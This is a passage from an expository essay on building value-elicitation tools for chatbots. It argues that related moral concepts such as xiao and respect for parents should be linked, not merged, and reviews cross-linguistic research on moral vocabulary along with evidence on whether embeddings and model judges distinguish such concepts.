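Neither project records whether one value is more demanding than another. The graph's links show only that concepts are related or occur together, and opposites could be linked in the same way. A values record needs links with more exact meanings. Three types would cover most cases, if "advice" means advice in the situations the list is for.

| Link | When it applies | Example |
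|---|---|---|
| Same as | Both values lead to the same advice | "Honouring your mother and father" and "respect for parents" |
| Narrower than | The first value asks for everything the second does, and for something more | Xiao and "respect for parents" |
| Overlaps with | The values share some advice, but each asks for something the other doesn't | "Family loyalty" and "respect for parents" |

Two questions would usually be enough to choose between them. The tool asks people who named xiao whether they accept everything on the card about respect, and asks people who named respect the same about the card on xiao. If both groups say yes, the values are the same. If only the first group says yes, xiao is narrower than respect. If both groups say no, the values overlap only partly or not at all.

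In the trial of moral graph elicitation, participants answered only one of these questions, about the card that had replaced their own, so their 95% approval rate doesn't show whether the relation between the two cards was "same as" or "narrower than".

An entry for xiao might contain the following:

- **Name:** xiao (Chinese)
- **Participant's description:** caring for my parents while they live, mourning them properly and making offerings afterwards
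- **English renderings:** "filial piety"; "devotion to parents, including after their death"
- **Links:** narrower than "respect for parents"; overlaps with "family loyalty"
- **Where the advice differs:** funerals, mourning, anniversaries of a death
- **Who assigned the links:** five people who named xiao and five who named respect

### How links change a vote count

Suppose forty people who name "personal independence" join the hundred in the earlier example. Each of the 140 has one vote, and the value with the most support will influence a chatbot the most. These numbers are also invented.

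| Entry | No links | Pooling "same as" | Also pooling "narrower than" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal independence | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Respect for parents | 30 | 55 | 75 |
| Honouring your mother and father | 25 | Counted with respect | Counted with respect |
| Family loyalty | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Xiao | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Without links, independence wins with 29% of the vote, although most people named some form of respect for their parents. Pooling the two entries that mean the same thing gives respect 55 votes and first place. Adding the twenty people who named xiao brings it to 75, a majority. Xiao also keeps its own entry with twenty votes. The last column adds up to 160 because those twenty people count once towards respect and once towards xiao.

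Support for a narrower concept can count towards the broader one it is linked to, but not the reverse. People who named xiao want children to respect their parents, but the 55 people who named respect haven't asked for offerings. If the tool counted them towards xiao as well, it would report 75 supporters for a practice that only 20 had mentioned. The researchers who merged statements for Anthropic did something similar when they kept "fair and impartial" and dropped "fair", because they counted support for the broader demand as support for the narrower one.

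The tool shouldn't transfer votes across "overlaps with" links. If family loyalty's 25 votes went to respect, respect would have 100 votes, the same total as when the tool merged everything at a similarity threshold of 0.70. Even xiao's 20 votes may not all belong to respect, because some of those voters might think that respect without ritual is empty. The tool should ask them before it pools their votes.

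### More entries, more judgments and the question of who decides

The main drawback is the extra labour. Without merging, the roughly 485 cards in the American trial would have formed 117,370 possible pairs, about 33 times as many as the canonical cards did. That is too many to ask participants two questions about each, so a tool would need embeddings to suggest the likely ones. If the embeddings missed a pair, support would stay split between its two entries, but both would remain on the list.

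The wrong type of link would do more damage. If a model marked xiao as "same as" respect for parents, the link would recreate the false merge, because the tool would again treat the two as interchangeable. A model judge could assign links cheaply, and experts could do it with more knowledge, but either would be deciding for the participants. *Comparativists and cosmopolitans on cross cultural conversations* makes a related complaint about Taylor, that he depicts the people under study as "hermeneutic patients rather than hermeneutic agents", meaning that others interpret them and they do no interpreting themselves. Putting the two questions to the people who named the values would avoid this, but interviews would take longer.

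Small groups' entries would still receive few votes. Pooling helps the broader value that a rare one contributes to, but not the rare value itself. A tool could reserve some judgments for such entries. If each of the 500 people in the American trial had given one of their three judgments to a rarely named value, and each value had needed 15 readers, 33 such values could have been judged. That would have left a third fewer judgments for all the other comparisons.

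Linking two values also doesn't determine which one a chatbot should follow. The musician whose mother died fourteen months ago still needs an answer about performing again, and respect for parents and xiao may support different answers. But the link would record that the two values differ over mourning, so a chatbot with access to it could ask what the musician's family expects before giving advice.

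## Do moral words differ in meaning between languages?

Keeping related values separate but linked takes extra work, which is worthwhile only if speakers of different languages mean different things by words that dictionaries treat as equivalent. The philosophers' examples aren't enough to show whether they do. Psychologists and linguists have studied the question by asking ordinary speakers or analyzing large amounts of their writing, and some of the clearest results concern the word "immoral".

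### Spitting, killing and *bu daode*

The usual Chinese translation of "immoral" is *bu daode*. Buchtel, Guan and colleagues (2015), in *Immorality East and West*, checked this with 47 bilingual students in Hong Kong. Of the 16 students asked to translate "immoral", 15 wrote *bu daode*. The other 31 were given a choice between *bu daode* and a word closer to "evil", and all of them chose *bu daode*.

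The researchers then asked 609 students in Vancouver, Melbourne, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing to describe what a really immoral person does. Killing was among the ten most common answers in Canada and Australia, but Chinese students almost never mentioned it. Many students in mainland China, but hardly any Western students, mentioned spitting in the street.

People who list examples write down what comes to mind first, so they may leave out an act because it is rare or too obvious. In a second study, 480 students therefore classified each of the same 26 acts as immoral, wrong but not best described as "immoral", or not wrong at all.

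| Act | Western students who chose "immoral" | Beijing students who chose *bu daode* |
|---|---|---|
| Spitting on a public street | 11% | 70% |
| Killing a person | 81% | 42% |

All the Beijing students thought killing was wrong, but 58% said *bu daode* wasn't the best word for it. Buchtel and colleagues suggest that these students may see killing as a matter for the law, and as too extreme for a word about how well someone has cultivated their character.

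In a third study, 443 people in the United States and mainland China also rated how harmful and how uncivilised each act was. The more harmful Americans considered an act, the more of them called it immoral (a correlation of 0.92). Chinese participants' use of *bu daode* correlated much more strongly with incivility (0.83) than with harm (0.27), even though the two groups largely agreed about which acts were harmful (0.80). Individuals' ratings showed the same pattern as these group averages. The acts a Chinese participant called *bu daode* and the acts that person called merely wrong differed more in incivility than in harm. For Americans, the acts they called immoral and those they called merely wrong differed more in harm than in incivility.

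*Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming* (Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius, 2018) reports similar results from asking people to list at least five examples. Of 60 Americans, 82% listed killing as immoral, as did 38% of 61 Lithuanians asked about the Lithuanian equivalent. Only one of 57 Chinese participants listed it as *bu daode*. The Chinese participants' most common answers were being loud in public (49%), littering (47%) and spitting (42%). The Americans were older on average and came from an online work platform, while the others came from universities, so age and background may explain some of the difference.

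Other participants listed behaviour that was "uncultured", or *bu wenming* in Chinese. Seven of the ten most common *bu wenming* acts were also among the ten most common *bu daode* acts. In English, the two lists shared only stealing. "Uncultured" may be a poor match for *bu wenming*, which can also mean "uncivilised", and a better translation might have produced more overlap in English.

Dranseika and colleagues also looked for a Chinese word that fits "immoral" better, testing *bu lunli*, which concerns human relationships, with 52 people and *bu hefa*, which means "illegal", with 58. The ten most common *bu lunli* acts included only two from the American top ten for "immoral", while the *bu hefa* list included four: killing, stealing, cheating and rape. By this count *bu hefa* is the closest match, although no translator would use it for "immoral". The researchers point out that the overlap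 might exist only because laws forbid the worst acts.

These results affect how a consultation should word its questions. Unfilial conduct, the failure to practise xiao, was among the most common examples of *bu lunli*, at 19%. The nearest item on the *bu daode* list was not providing for one's parents, at 7%. A tool that asked Chinese participants about *daode* might therefore collect fewer answers about xiao than one that asked about *lunli*. Translating the answers could cause another error. If someone in Shanghai wanted a chatbot to discourage *bu daode* behaviour and the tool recorded this as "immoral behaviour", the chatbot might warn users against violence but not against playing loud music on a train.

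### A Mongolian word coined to mean "morality"

Mongolian is an unusual test case because its word for morality began as a translation. In *Mongolian yos surtakhuun and WEIRD "morality"*, Berniūnas (2019) explains that Mongolians coined *yos surtakhuun* early in the Soviet period for a European notion that had reached them through Russian. *Yos* is an older word for custom, rule or the proper way of doing things, and *surtakhuun* means roughly "things that have been taught". "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and describes the societies psychologists study most.

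Berniūnas asked 95 people, mostly students at the National University of Mongolia, for examples of either moral or immoral behaviour. Of the 46 who listed moral behaviour, 41% mentioned respect. Of the 49 who listed immoral behaviour, 33% mentioned disrespect, and 16% each mentioned lying and being a burden to others. Only two people mentioned killing. Respect in this sense extends to elders, parents and the natural environment, and a Mongolian friend told Berniūnas that lying also shows disrespect.

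The coined word seems to have taken on the associations of *yos*, even though its inventors meant it to match a European word. But the evidence is weaker than for Chinese. The lists had only about three items each, perhaps because the task came at the end of a longer questionnaire, and Berniūnas grouped the answers alone. Older people and herders might also answer differently from students.

### Two concepts, or one concept and different judgments?

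People can apply a word to different acts for two reasons. They may use the word for the same concept but judge the acts differently, as when a vegetarian calls eating meat cruel and a butcher doesn't. Or they may judge the acts alike but use the word for different concepts. Davidson thought evidence can't always decide between these explanations, but it can make one much more plausible.

The results on killing suggest that *bu daode* and "immoral" express different concepts. All the Beijing students judged killing wrong, but more than half did not call it *bu daode*. The results on spitting are harder to interpret, because some of the Western students may not have considered it wrong at all. That would be a difference in judgment, which could arise even if the two words had the same meaning.

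People who share a language can still mean different things by the same moral word. Students in Hong Kong answered in Chinese about *bu daode*, but their answers fell between those from Beijing and those from the West. Buchtel and colleagues attribute this to Hong Kong's mixed heritage. A tool that assigned *bu daode* one meaning for all Chinese speakers would therefore be wrong about some of them.

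Researchers can separate concepts from judgments by leaving the moral word out. In a task associated with the psychologist Elliot Turiel, they describe an act and ask whether it would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it, and whether it would be wrong in other places. Turiel's followers count an act as a moral violation if people say yes to both, and as a breach of convention if its wrongness depends on local rules. Researchers can then compare these answers with the words people use. The table assumes that English speakers reserve "immoral" for acts that are wrong regardless of the rules.

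| What someone who calls spitting *bu daode* says about it | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| It is wrong even where the authorities allow it, and in other countries too | The concept may be the same as "immoral", but this person thinks it covers more acts |
| It is wrong only where a rule or custom forbids it | *Bu daode* is a different concept from "immoral" |

*Are there different moral domains?* (Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa, 2016) used this approach in Mongolia. Participants treated all five kinds of violation tested, including harm and unfairness, as moral violations. Mongolians may therefore condemn harm much as Westerners do but not think of it first when they hear *yos surtakhuun*. If so, the lists reflect a difference between the words more than a difference in moral judgment.

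Berniūnas, Dranseika and Silius tested Chinese, American and Lithuanian participants for *Moralization East and West*. Dranseika and colleagues report that the Chinese participants treated breaches of convention as moral violations more often than the Americans did. This makes it more likely that the two groups judge acts such as spitting differently, though the Chinese term *bu daode* could also differ in meaning from "immoral".

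Researchers could test this more directly by asking the same bilingual person, some weeks apart, whether spitting is "immoral" and whether it is *bu daode*. The person's opinion of spitting is unlikely to have changed much, so a different answer would suggest that the words differ. Some people answer surveys differently in their two languages whatever the topic, so the researchers would also need comparison questions without moral words. The bilingual students in Hong Kong translated "immoral" but didn't say which acts it covers, so they might have paired words they would use differently.

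### Fairness as two values

A questionnaire can also avoid having to translate a moral word by asking people whether they agree with whole statements. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) used this method to revise moral foundations theory, which holds that cultures build their moralities on a few widely available kinds of concern. The theory originally listed care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Atari and colleagues split fairness into equality and proportionality, the idea that people should be rewarded according to what they contribute.

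One study surveyed 3,902 people in 19 countries, in languages that included Arabic, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. Its equality statements included the claim that the world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money, and its proportionality statements included the claim that harder-working people should end up with more. Equality and proportionality scores were only weakly correlated, at 0.21 on average. The correlation ranged from −0.04 in Belgium, which was indistinguishable from zero, to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates, where one score still accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the other (0.47² ≈ 0.22).

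In every country studied, a tool that merged equality and proportionality under "fairness" would therefore combine people who want different things. This supports the critics of merging, though the finding mostly concerns economic fairness, since all six equality statements are about money, rewards or resources. Someone who cares about equal treatment in court might disagree with all of them. Atari and colleagues also report that equality and proportionality are more separate in more Western societies, but their estimate is too imprecise to rely on (a correlation of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.32).

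The researchers also tested whether people in different countries use the statements in the same way. If they don't, two people with the same underlying concern may give different answers. Five of the six foundations passed, but purity failed because about 40% of the estimates of how readily people agree with its statements differed between countries, above an accepted limit of 25%. The statement that performed worst was that people should treat the human body like a temple. A gap between two countries' average purity scores might therefore come from the wording instead of people's values.

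Researchers disagree about how well the older version of the questionnaire works across countries. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* describes its five-part structure as stable across 30 societies, whereas Atari and colleagues cite a study of 27 countries that found its scores weren't comparable. But even a stable structure wouldn't show that people share particular concepts, since everyone responds to statements the researchers chose. The new questionnaire includes a statement about obeying parents, which counts towards authority, but none about mourning them, so a Confucian scholar and a strict American father could get identical scores even if their ideas of what children owe their parents differ.

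### Comparing whole vocabularies

Studies of single words might have picked out the exceptions. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared words for 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages. They used embeddings trained on Wikipedia as a record of how people use words, not to merge anything. For each word, they found the 100 closest words in the same language, then checked whether the translations of those words were similarly close in the other language. For example, "beautiful" is quite close to "colourful" in English (a similarity of 0.55), but *beau* is much further from *multicolore* in French (0.22).

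They scored each meaning's alignment as a correlation, so 1 would mean that its neighbours lie at matching distances in both languages. Words for numbers, times and close relatives scored highest, at roughly 0.5 to 0.8. "Food" scored 0.42, "sad" 0.32 and "move" only 0.14. These scores are low partly because the method is noisy. When the researchers compared two different collections of English text, the average was only 0.53. But noise doesn't explain why words aligned better between languages whose speakers had similar cultures, even after controlling for geography and common ancestry.

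Thompson and colleagues also compared their scores with bilingual people's similarity ratings for Dutch and English translation pairs. The correlation was 0.33, so the method picks up some of what speakers notice but misses a good deal. The researchers deliberately chose words that should translate easily, so their results can't show how well xiao or ubuntu would align. The high scores for family words don't help much either, because speakers of two languages can agree exactly on who counts as a mother but disagree about what to do when she dies.

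Moral words are mostly abstract, and researchers disagree about whether abstract words vary more between languages than concrete ones. Thompson and colleagues found no reliable relation between concreteness and alignment. Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found that abstract meanings varied more across 35 languages. They compared each of about 10,000 words with all the others, both near and far in meaning, and they think this explains the different result. They found the same pattern in 38,500 English essays by people with different first languages. Even the best essays showed traces of the writer's first language, so these differences may remain when people answer a consultation in fluent English.

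### Grief, regret and anxiety

Many values involve emotions, such as the lasting grief that Confucius expected of Zai Wo. In *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (2019), Jackson, Watts and colleagues studied 24 emotion concepts in 2,474 languages from 20 families. They looked for colexification, the use of one word for two concepts. Persian has one word that means both grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one that means both grief and anxiety. Such words often arise when speakers see two concepts as similar.

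For each language family, the researchers grouped emotions that tend to share a word. Anxiety was close to fear in one Asian language family but closer to grief and regret in another. The researchers then measured how well the groups in any two families matched, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The average was 0.09 for emotions and 0.35 for colours. When they kept only the matches that were clearly better than chance, the averages rose to 0.22 and 0.41, so emotions still varied more than colours.

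Speakers can tell two feelings apart even when their language uses one word for both. English speakers, for example, use "love" for both a spouse and a child without confusing the two feelings. Thompson and colleagues found that a measure based on colexification predicted the Dutch–English similarity ratings much less well than their own measure did. The 0.09 is therefore better evidence of differences in how languages group emotions than of differences in what their speakers feel.

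Jackson and colleagues also found that in nearly all the language families, how pleasant an emotion is and how much it arouses the body best predicted which emotions would cluster together. Pleasant and unpleasant emotions seldom fell in the same cluster, though some Austronesian languages have one word for both pity and love.

### Why shared dimensions don't make shared concepts

An older finding looks even more favourable to merging. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood developed the semantic differential, in which people rate a word on scales between opposites, such as good and bad or strong and weak. According to *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki, 2026), three dimensions accounted for most of the variation in such ratings across many language communities: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak)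 and activity (active or passive).

Particular concepts could still differ greatly despite this result, because three numbers contain very little information about a word. The ratings below are invented and run from −3 to 3.

| | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Respect for parents | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Honesty | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

In these ratings, xiao is closer to honesty than to respect for parents, though it has much less to do with honesty. The ratings record that people admire all three, but not whether they involve parents, mourning or telling the truth. Every culture could use the same three dimensions and still have moral concepts that no other culture has.

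A word and its translation can also fall at different points on a dimension that both languages share, such as good versus bad. Thompson and colleagues mention that "impressed" is clearly positive in English, while its Italian counterpart, *impressionato*, is more negative.

Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, compared about 1,000 concepts across 53 languages. They described each concept by its closeness to 13 broad dimensions, such as colour, number, emotion and social life, and separately by its closeness to its nearest neighbours in meaning. Languages agreed more on the broad dimensions (an average rescaled correlation of 0.63) than on the neighbours (0.33). Averaging over groups of words might produce some of this difference, but the 13 dimensions also produced higher agreement than nearly all of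 10,000 random groupings.

Lewis and colleagues found that languages agreed more about how words relate within a cluster, such as foods or body parts, than about how the clusters relate to one another. This looks like the opposite of the other team's result, but the two teams measured different things, so both may be right. Still, it would be premature to conclude that languages always agree on the large scale and differ on the small one.

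Sikora and colleagues tested whether a shared dimension has the same content in different languages. They used Polish, English and French words that people had rated for pleasantness, arousal and, except in French, dominance (how much control a person feels). For each language, they found the direction in an embedding space that best predicted each set of ratings. All three languages shared one embedding space, so the researchers could compare these directions by cosine similarity.

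| 95% interval for cosine similarity (higher means more alike) | Pleasantness | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Polish | 0.87 to 0.89 | 0.79 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| English and French | 0.69 to 0.80 | 0.64 to 0.73 | No French ratings |
| Polish and French | 0.64 to 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.74 | No French ratings |

English and Polish speakers agreed closely about what is pleasant but less about what involves control. Dominance was more associated with monarchs, warlords and demons in the Polish data, and with kitchens, meals and other parts of everyday life in the English data. This might be a cultural difference, but the word lists also differed in content, and Sikora and colleagues warn that some of the contrasts came from the texts used to train the embeddings. The French figures may be lower partly because the French list was much shorter, with about 1,000 usable words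 compared with more than 13,000 in English.

None of these ratings was about morality, but the method works with any rating people can give to words. Researchers could have Chinese speakers rate acts by how *bu daode* they are and English speakers rate acts by how immoral they are, then compare the two directions. Both groups would need to rate the same acts, and to rate separately how wrong each act is, so that the researchers didn't mistake a difference in judgment for a difference in meaning.

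## Can embeddings and model judges tell related moral concepts apart?

Almost all bilingual students in Hong Kong translated "immoral" as *bu daode*, yet Chinese and Western students applied the two terms to very different acts. A tool that merges values can preserve such a difference only if its embeddings or model judge detect it. Embeddings often don't, partly because of how engineers train them. Much less is known about model judges, because researchers have mostly tested them on other tasks.

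### How an encoder learns to match translations

An encoder is a model that turns text into embeddings. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2020) describe LaBSE, a Google encoder for 109 languages, in *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding*. They trained it on 6 billion pairs of translated sentences from web pages so that a sentence and its translation would get similar embeddings. In theory the two embeddings should be identical, according to *Finetuning a Kalaallisut-English machine translation system using web-crawled data* (2022).

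Training goes through the pairs in batches of 4,096. For each sentence, the encoder has to pick out the right translation from all those in the batch. A number called the loss measures how badly it does, and training adjusts the encoder to make the loss smaller. *LEALLA* (2023), a paper on smaller encoders, defines this loss. For sentence number *i* in the batch, it equals −log *p*ᵢ, where

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(s_{ii}-m)}{\exp(s_{ii}-m)+\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(s_{ij})}$$

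Here *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity score between sentence *i* and translation *j*, so *s*ᵢᵢ is the score of the correct translation. The sum covers all the other translations in the batch. Subtracting the margin *m*, which is 0.3 in LaBSE, from the correct translation's score makes the task harder. The full loss also includes the same calculation from translation to original.

Suppose the right translation scores 8 and the only other sentence in the batch scores 5. The fraction is then about 0.94 and the loss 0.07. If the other sentence scored 7.7 instead, the fraction would fall to 0.5 and the loss would rise to 0.69. Training can reduce the loss by raising the first score or lowering the second, so it pulls translations together and pushes other pairs apart.

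Training therefore places conventional translations close together by design. Translators use the best phrase available, and the loss treats that phrase as a perfect match. Every web page that translates *bu daode* as "immoral" pulls the two terms together, but the pair doesn't show that Chinese speakers apply *bu daode* more readily to spitting than to killing. Pages that translate *xiao* as "respect for parents" pull those terms together in the same way.

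Training does little to push closely related concepts apart, because the wrong answers are just the other translations in the batch. Feng and colleagues ran 50,000 batches, or about 205 million pairs. Suppose one pair in a million translates xiao as "filial piety" and another one in a million contains "respect for parents". Xiao would come up about 205 times, each time with 4,095 wrong answers, so "respect for parents" would be among them less than once, on average, in all of training (205 × 4,095 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.84). The encoder would nearly always have to tell filial piety only from unrelated subjects such as train timetables. Researchers can add wrong answers that closely resemble the right one, but Feng and colleagues found that this brought no further gain.

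LaBSE can still make fine distinctions. It started from a language model trained partly on 17 billion monolingual sentences, and that model may already separate "filial piety" from "respect for parents" in English. LaBSE also found the right English translation for 87.7% of Chinese sentences in a large collection of United Nations documents. But a translation test counts the conventional rendering as correct, so an encoder that treated *bu daode* and "immoral" as identical would score no worse.

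Some evidence suggests that this pull is weaker for culture-specific terms. *C-Mining* (2026) translated terms from five languages into English and measured how far their embeddings moved. Culture-specific terms moved further than neutral ones in every language. However, the study had identified those terms by looking for words whose embeddings were misaligned between languages, so the result partly reflects how the terms were chosen. Sikora and colleagues also warn that a shared embedding space may be misaligned for culturally specific terms and words without close equivalents. A common term with a standard translation may therefore have almost the same embedding as that translation, while a rare term's embedding may be far from those of all English phrases, including good translations.

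Models without this kind of training give very different results. *Where meanings converge and diverge* (2026) uses two general multilingual models to compare how 196 concepts relate to one another in 81 languages. On a scale where 0 would mean identical relations, the average dissimilarity between languages was 0.91 in one model and 0.93 in the other. Social and cultural concepts matched somewhat better (0.87 in the first model) than concepts of nature and motion (0.92), so cultural vocabulary does not always vary most. These figures probably overstate the differences between languages, because Feng and colleagues report that models of this type match sentences poorly without further training.

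### Why words of praise look alike

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked in language model embeddings for the broad dimensions, such as good versus bad, that Osgood found in people's ratings of words. They took 301 words and 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, and measured where each word's embedding falls between the two opposites on each scale. These positions correlated with ratings by US adults at roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Three dimensions accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation across the 28 scales, compared with about 11% if the scales had been unrelated. The first dimension was good versus bad, as in Osgood's work.

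The scales also influenced one another. When the researchers moved the embedding of "winter" towards "beautiful", the model associated winter more with kindness too. Two virtues may therefore score as similar partly because people praise both. The finding that three dimensions capture half the variation applies only to the 28 scales the researchers selected, and the remaining variation in an embedding could still separate xiao from honesty. The researchers also studied the embeddings of single words inside language models, which may differ from those from sentence encoders.

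Sentence encoders showed a similar tendency in an earlier study, *Morality is Non-Binary* (Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah, 2024). The study tested whether an encoder called SimCSE separates the five original moral foundations, each split into a virtue and a vice, such as loyalty and betrayal, for ten categories in total. It compared the off-the-shelf encoder with two versions trained further on tweets from a collection of about 35,000, one using the moral labels that people had given the tweets and one without them.

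The researchers then used each version to sort the words of a separate moral dictionary into clusters. They scored the result by purity, the share of words that belong to the most common category in their cluster. Purity is 1 if no cluster mixes categories.

| Version of the encoder | Number of clusters that fitted best | Purity with ten clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | 2 | 0.56 |
| Trained further without labels | 15 | 0.45 |
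| Trained further with human labels | 9 | 0.71 |

The off-the-shelf encoder's two clusters correspond roughly to things people should and shouldn't do. Adding human labels helped separate the moral categories, which more text alone didn't do. Even with labels, neighbouring categories remained close. The average similarity was 0.55 between two betrayal words and 0.51 between a betrayal word and a subversion word. Tweets about both vices used words such as "Obama" and "protest", so the encoder may have picked up the political topic as well as the moral concern.

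More training of this kind wouldn't necessarily prevent the loss of xiao. Park and colleagues trained the encoder to place texts with the same label close together. Offerings to dead parents and obedience to living ones could both be labeled as respect for authority and tradition, and the encoder would then learn to group them. To learn the difference, it would need labels from people who distinguish the two. The tweets were in English and about American topics, and when annotators disagreed, the researchers used the majority's label, which removes minority readings before training begins.

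Encoders have improved since then. *CALE* (2025) describes encoders trained to represent the concept that a word expresses in its context. Their similarity scores correlated with human ratings at 0.57 to 0.68 in English, Finnish, Croatian and Slovene, higher than a general multilingual model's scores did. The ratings covered ordinary word pairs, so it is unclear whether this training also helps with moral terms.

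### Errors in both directions

An appendix to *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026), a study of how models judge moral dilemmas, gives examples of real matches that a high threshold would miss. It lists four pairs of English and Chinese passages and two pairs of phrases that a translator had matched by substituting local slang or a local website. For example, the English word "frenemy" became a Chinese expression that literally means "plastic sister".

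Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, give examples of the opposite error. They collected short morals that people and models wrote for the same stories in 14 languages. In two of the pairs they printed with high similarity scores, the morals clearly make different points. The table combines examples from both studies.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| "Frenemy" and "plastic sister" | 0.43 | Roughly |
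| English and Chinese passages about buying a meat smoker | 0.45 | Roughly |
| English and Chinese passages about a sister-in-law who lives with her mother | 0.54 | Roughly |
| English and Chinese passages about a false friend | 0.72 | Roughly |
| English and Chinese passages about owning a house before marriage | 0.77 | Roughly |
| "Fate takes strange paths" (German) and "Fate always finds you" (Dutch) | 0.80 | No |
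| "One must make sacrifices for others" (German) and "Those who make sacrifices have obligations" (Hungarian) | 0.88 | No |

A threshold of 0.85, the one used in the semiconductor project, would merge the two morals about sacrifice and leave every translated pair separate. The first of those morals is that everyone should make sacrifices, and the second is that people who do so take on obligations. A chatbot would give quite different advice depending on which one guided it. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 would match two of the translated pairs but also merge the two morals about fate.

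These examples show that both errors occur, but not how often, because both research teams picked them as illustrations. Wu and Piper used three encoders, only one of which Li and colleagues also used, and short sentences may score differently from long passages. The translated pairs also aren't perfect matches. The language model that translated them was instructed to adapt stories culturally where appropriate, and it replaced YouTube with the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu and made the sister-in-law about sixty. Some of the distance therefore reflects real differences in content, though none of the substitutions involves a moral concept.

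Scores for complete translations are more informative about missed merges. Li and colleagues translated 824 English dilemmas into Chinese and 1,048 Chinese dilemmas into English. The average similarity between original and translation was 0.71 for the English dilemmas and 0.79 for the Chinese ones. Two bilingual reviewers confirmed that a random sample of the translations kept the meaning and moral framing. Yet only 60% of the translations from English scored above 0.70, so a tool with that threshold would have treated the other 40% as different from their originals.

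When the researchers retranslated the English dilemmas with three other systems, the new Chinese versions had an average similarity of 0.87 to 0.90 with the first one. Texts in one language thus looked much more alike than texts with the same content in two languages. If a consultation pools several languages under one threshold, a threshold low enough to match a Chinese card with its English equivalent could also merge distinct values that two Chinese speakers described in similar words. A tool could set a separate threshold for each pair of languages, but it would need examples of correct matches in each pair.

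### What embeddings show about personal meanings

Two studies from October 2026 use embeddings to measure how far people share a concept, without merging anything. In the first, Durstewitz and Denis Buehler asked 125 people to define nine everyday concepts, including a flower, a rose and a game of chess, in 100 to 150 characters of English. An encoder turned each definition into an embedding. Two people's definitions of a rose had an average similarity of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for a definition of a rose and one of a flower.

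For all nine concepts, the encoder placed definitions of the same concept closer together on average, but a gap of 0.09 makes it hard to set a threshold. At 0.70, a tool would leave the average pair of rose definitions unmerged. At 0.60, it would merge most of those pairs, but probably also many in which one person had defined a rose and the other a flower. Roses and flowers are a fair analogy for the harder cases in a list of values, because a rose is a kind of flower, much as xiao includes respect for parents and requires something more.

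The researchers also tested whether embeddings capture what is particular to one person. Participants chose which of two descriptions better matched their understanding of each concept, such as an oak in a forest or an orchid in a pot for "plant". The researchers predicted that each participant would choose the description whose embedding was closer to that of the participant's own definition. These predictions were right 63.0% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and people repeated their own choices 89.3% of the time. Predictions based on somebody else's definition were right 60.6% of the time. Using a person's own words added only about two percentage points, so the embeddings mostly captured what people had in common.

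In the second study, Durstewitz applied the method to a large collection of word associations. He tested whether people further apart in age gave less similar responses to 25 social, political and economic concepts. They did for ten, including "ethnicity" and "education", although the correlations were never much above 0.2. Embeddings can thus detect some differences between groups who use the same word, but such a weak signal would be hard for a tool to use when comparing two individual entries.

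He also gave the association task to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for 25 sensitive concepts on subjects such as violence, discrimination and mental health. For 22 of them, the model's answers were closer to the average person's than people's answers were to one another. The similarity scores among people's answers varied about 3.4 times as much as those among the model's. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because one model answered 20 times in place of a population. But a consultation that relies on one model to write or judge every card would have the same limitation.

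Both papers advise care in cross-cultural use. Encoders learn mainly from English and Western text, and they may distinguish concepts more finely in areas that this text covers well. If so, a similarity score of 0.80 might indicate a closer match between two entries about personal freedom than between two about mourning, or the reverse. Durstewitz and Buehler add that the standard tests of encoders check general similarity, not fine distinctions between texts about the same concept. Most of their participants weren't native English speakers, but all of them wrote in English, and none of the study's nine concepts was moral.

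### What the story morals show about language models

A model judge could avoid some of these problems because it can reason about the actions that two cards prescribe. We don't know whether it does so reliably for unfamiliar traditions, but Wu and Piper's main results show what models do when they write moral statements themselves.

The researchers took summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries, and translated every summary into all 14 languages. Three people per language wrote a moral for each story, which gave 588 human morals. Models wrote morals for the same stories, instructed to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country. Morals from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were more similar to individual people's morals than those were to one another, but they varied much less across languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in 12 of the 14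 languages.

The morals people wrote differed mainly between individuals. Two morals for the same story had an average similarity of 0.42 if the writers used different languages, and only about 0.01 more if they used the same one. Language and culture may matter little for this task, but the encoders may also have obscured part of the difference, since one of the three was LaBSE and another worked on English translations of the morals.

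Wu and Piper then had two models label each moral with any of ten broad values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. Morals written by models expressed common values, such as security and benevolence, more often than morals written by people, and rarer ones, such as power and hedonism, less often. Many human morals fit none of the ten values. "Fate always finds you", for example, describes life without recommending any obvious value.

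The labels can also depend heavily on the choice of judge. With the same instructions, GPT-4o found none of the ten values in 35.9% of the human morals (about 211), while Gemini 2.5 Flash found none in 4.8% (about 28). The two models still agreed on 85% of individual labels and ranked the values in much the same order. If judges differed this much in deciding whether two cards match, a consultation's interviews could produce a long list of values with one judge and a short list with another.

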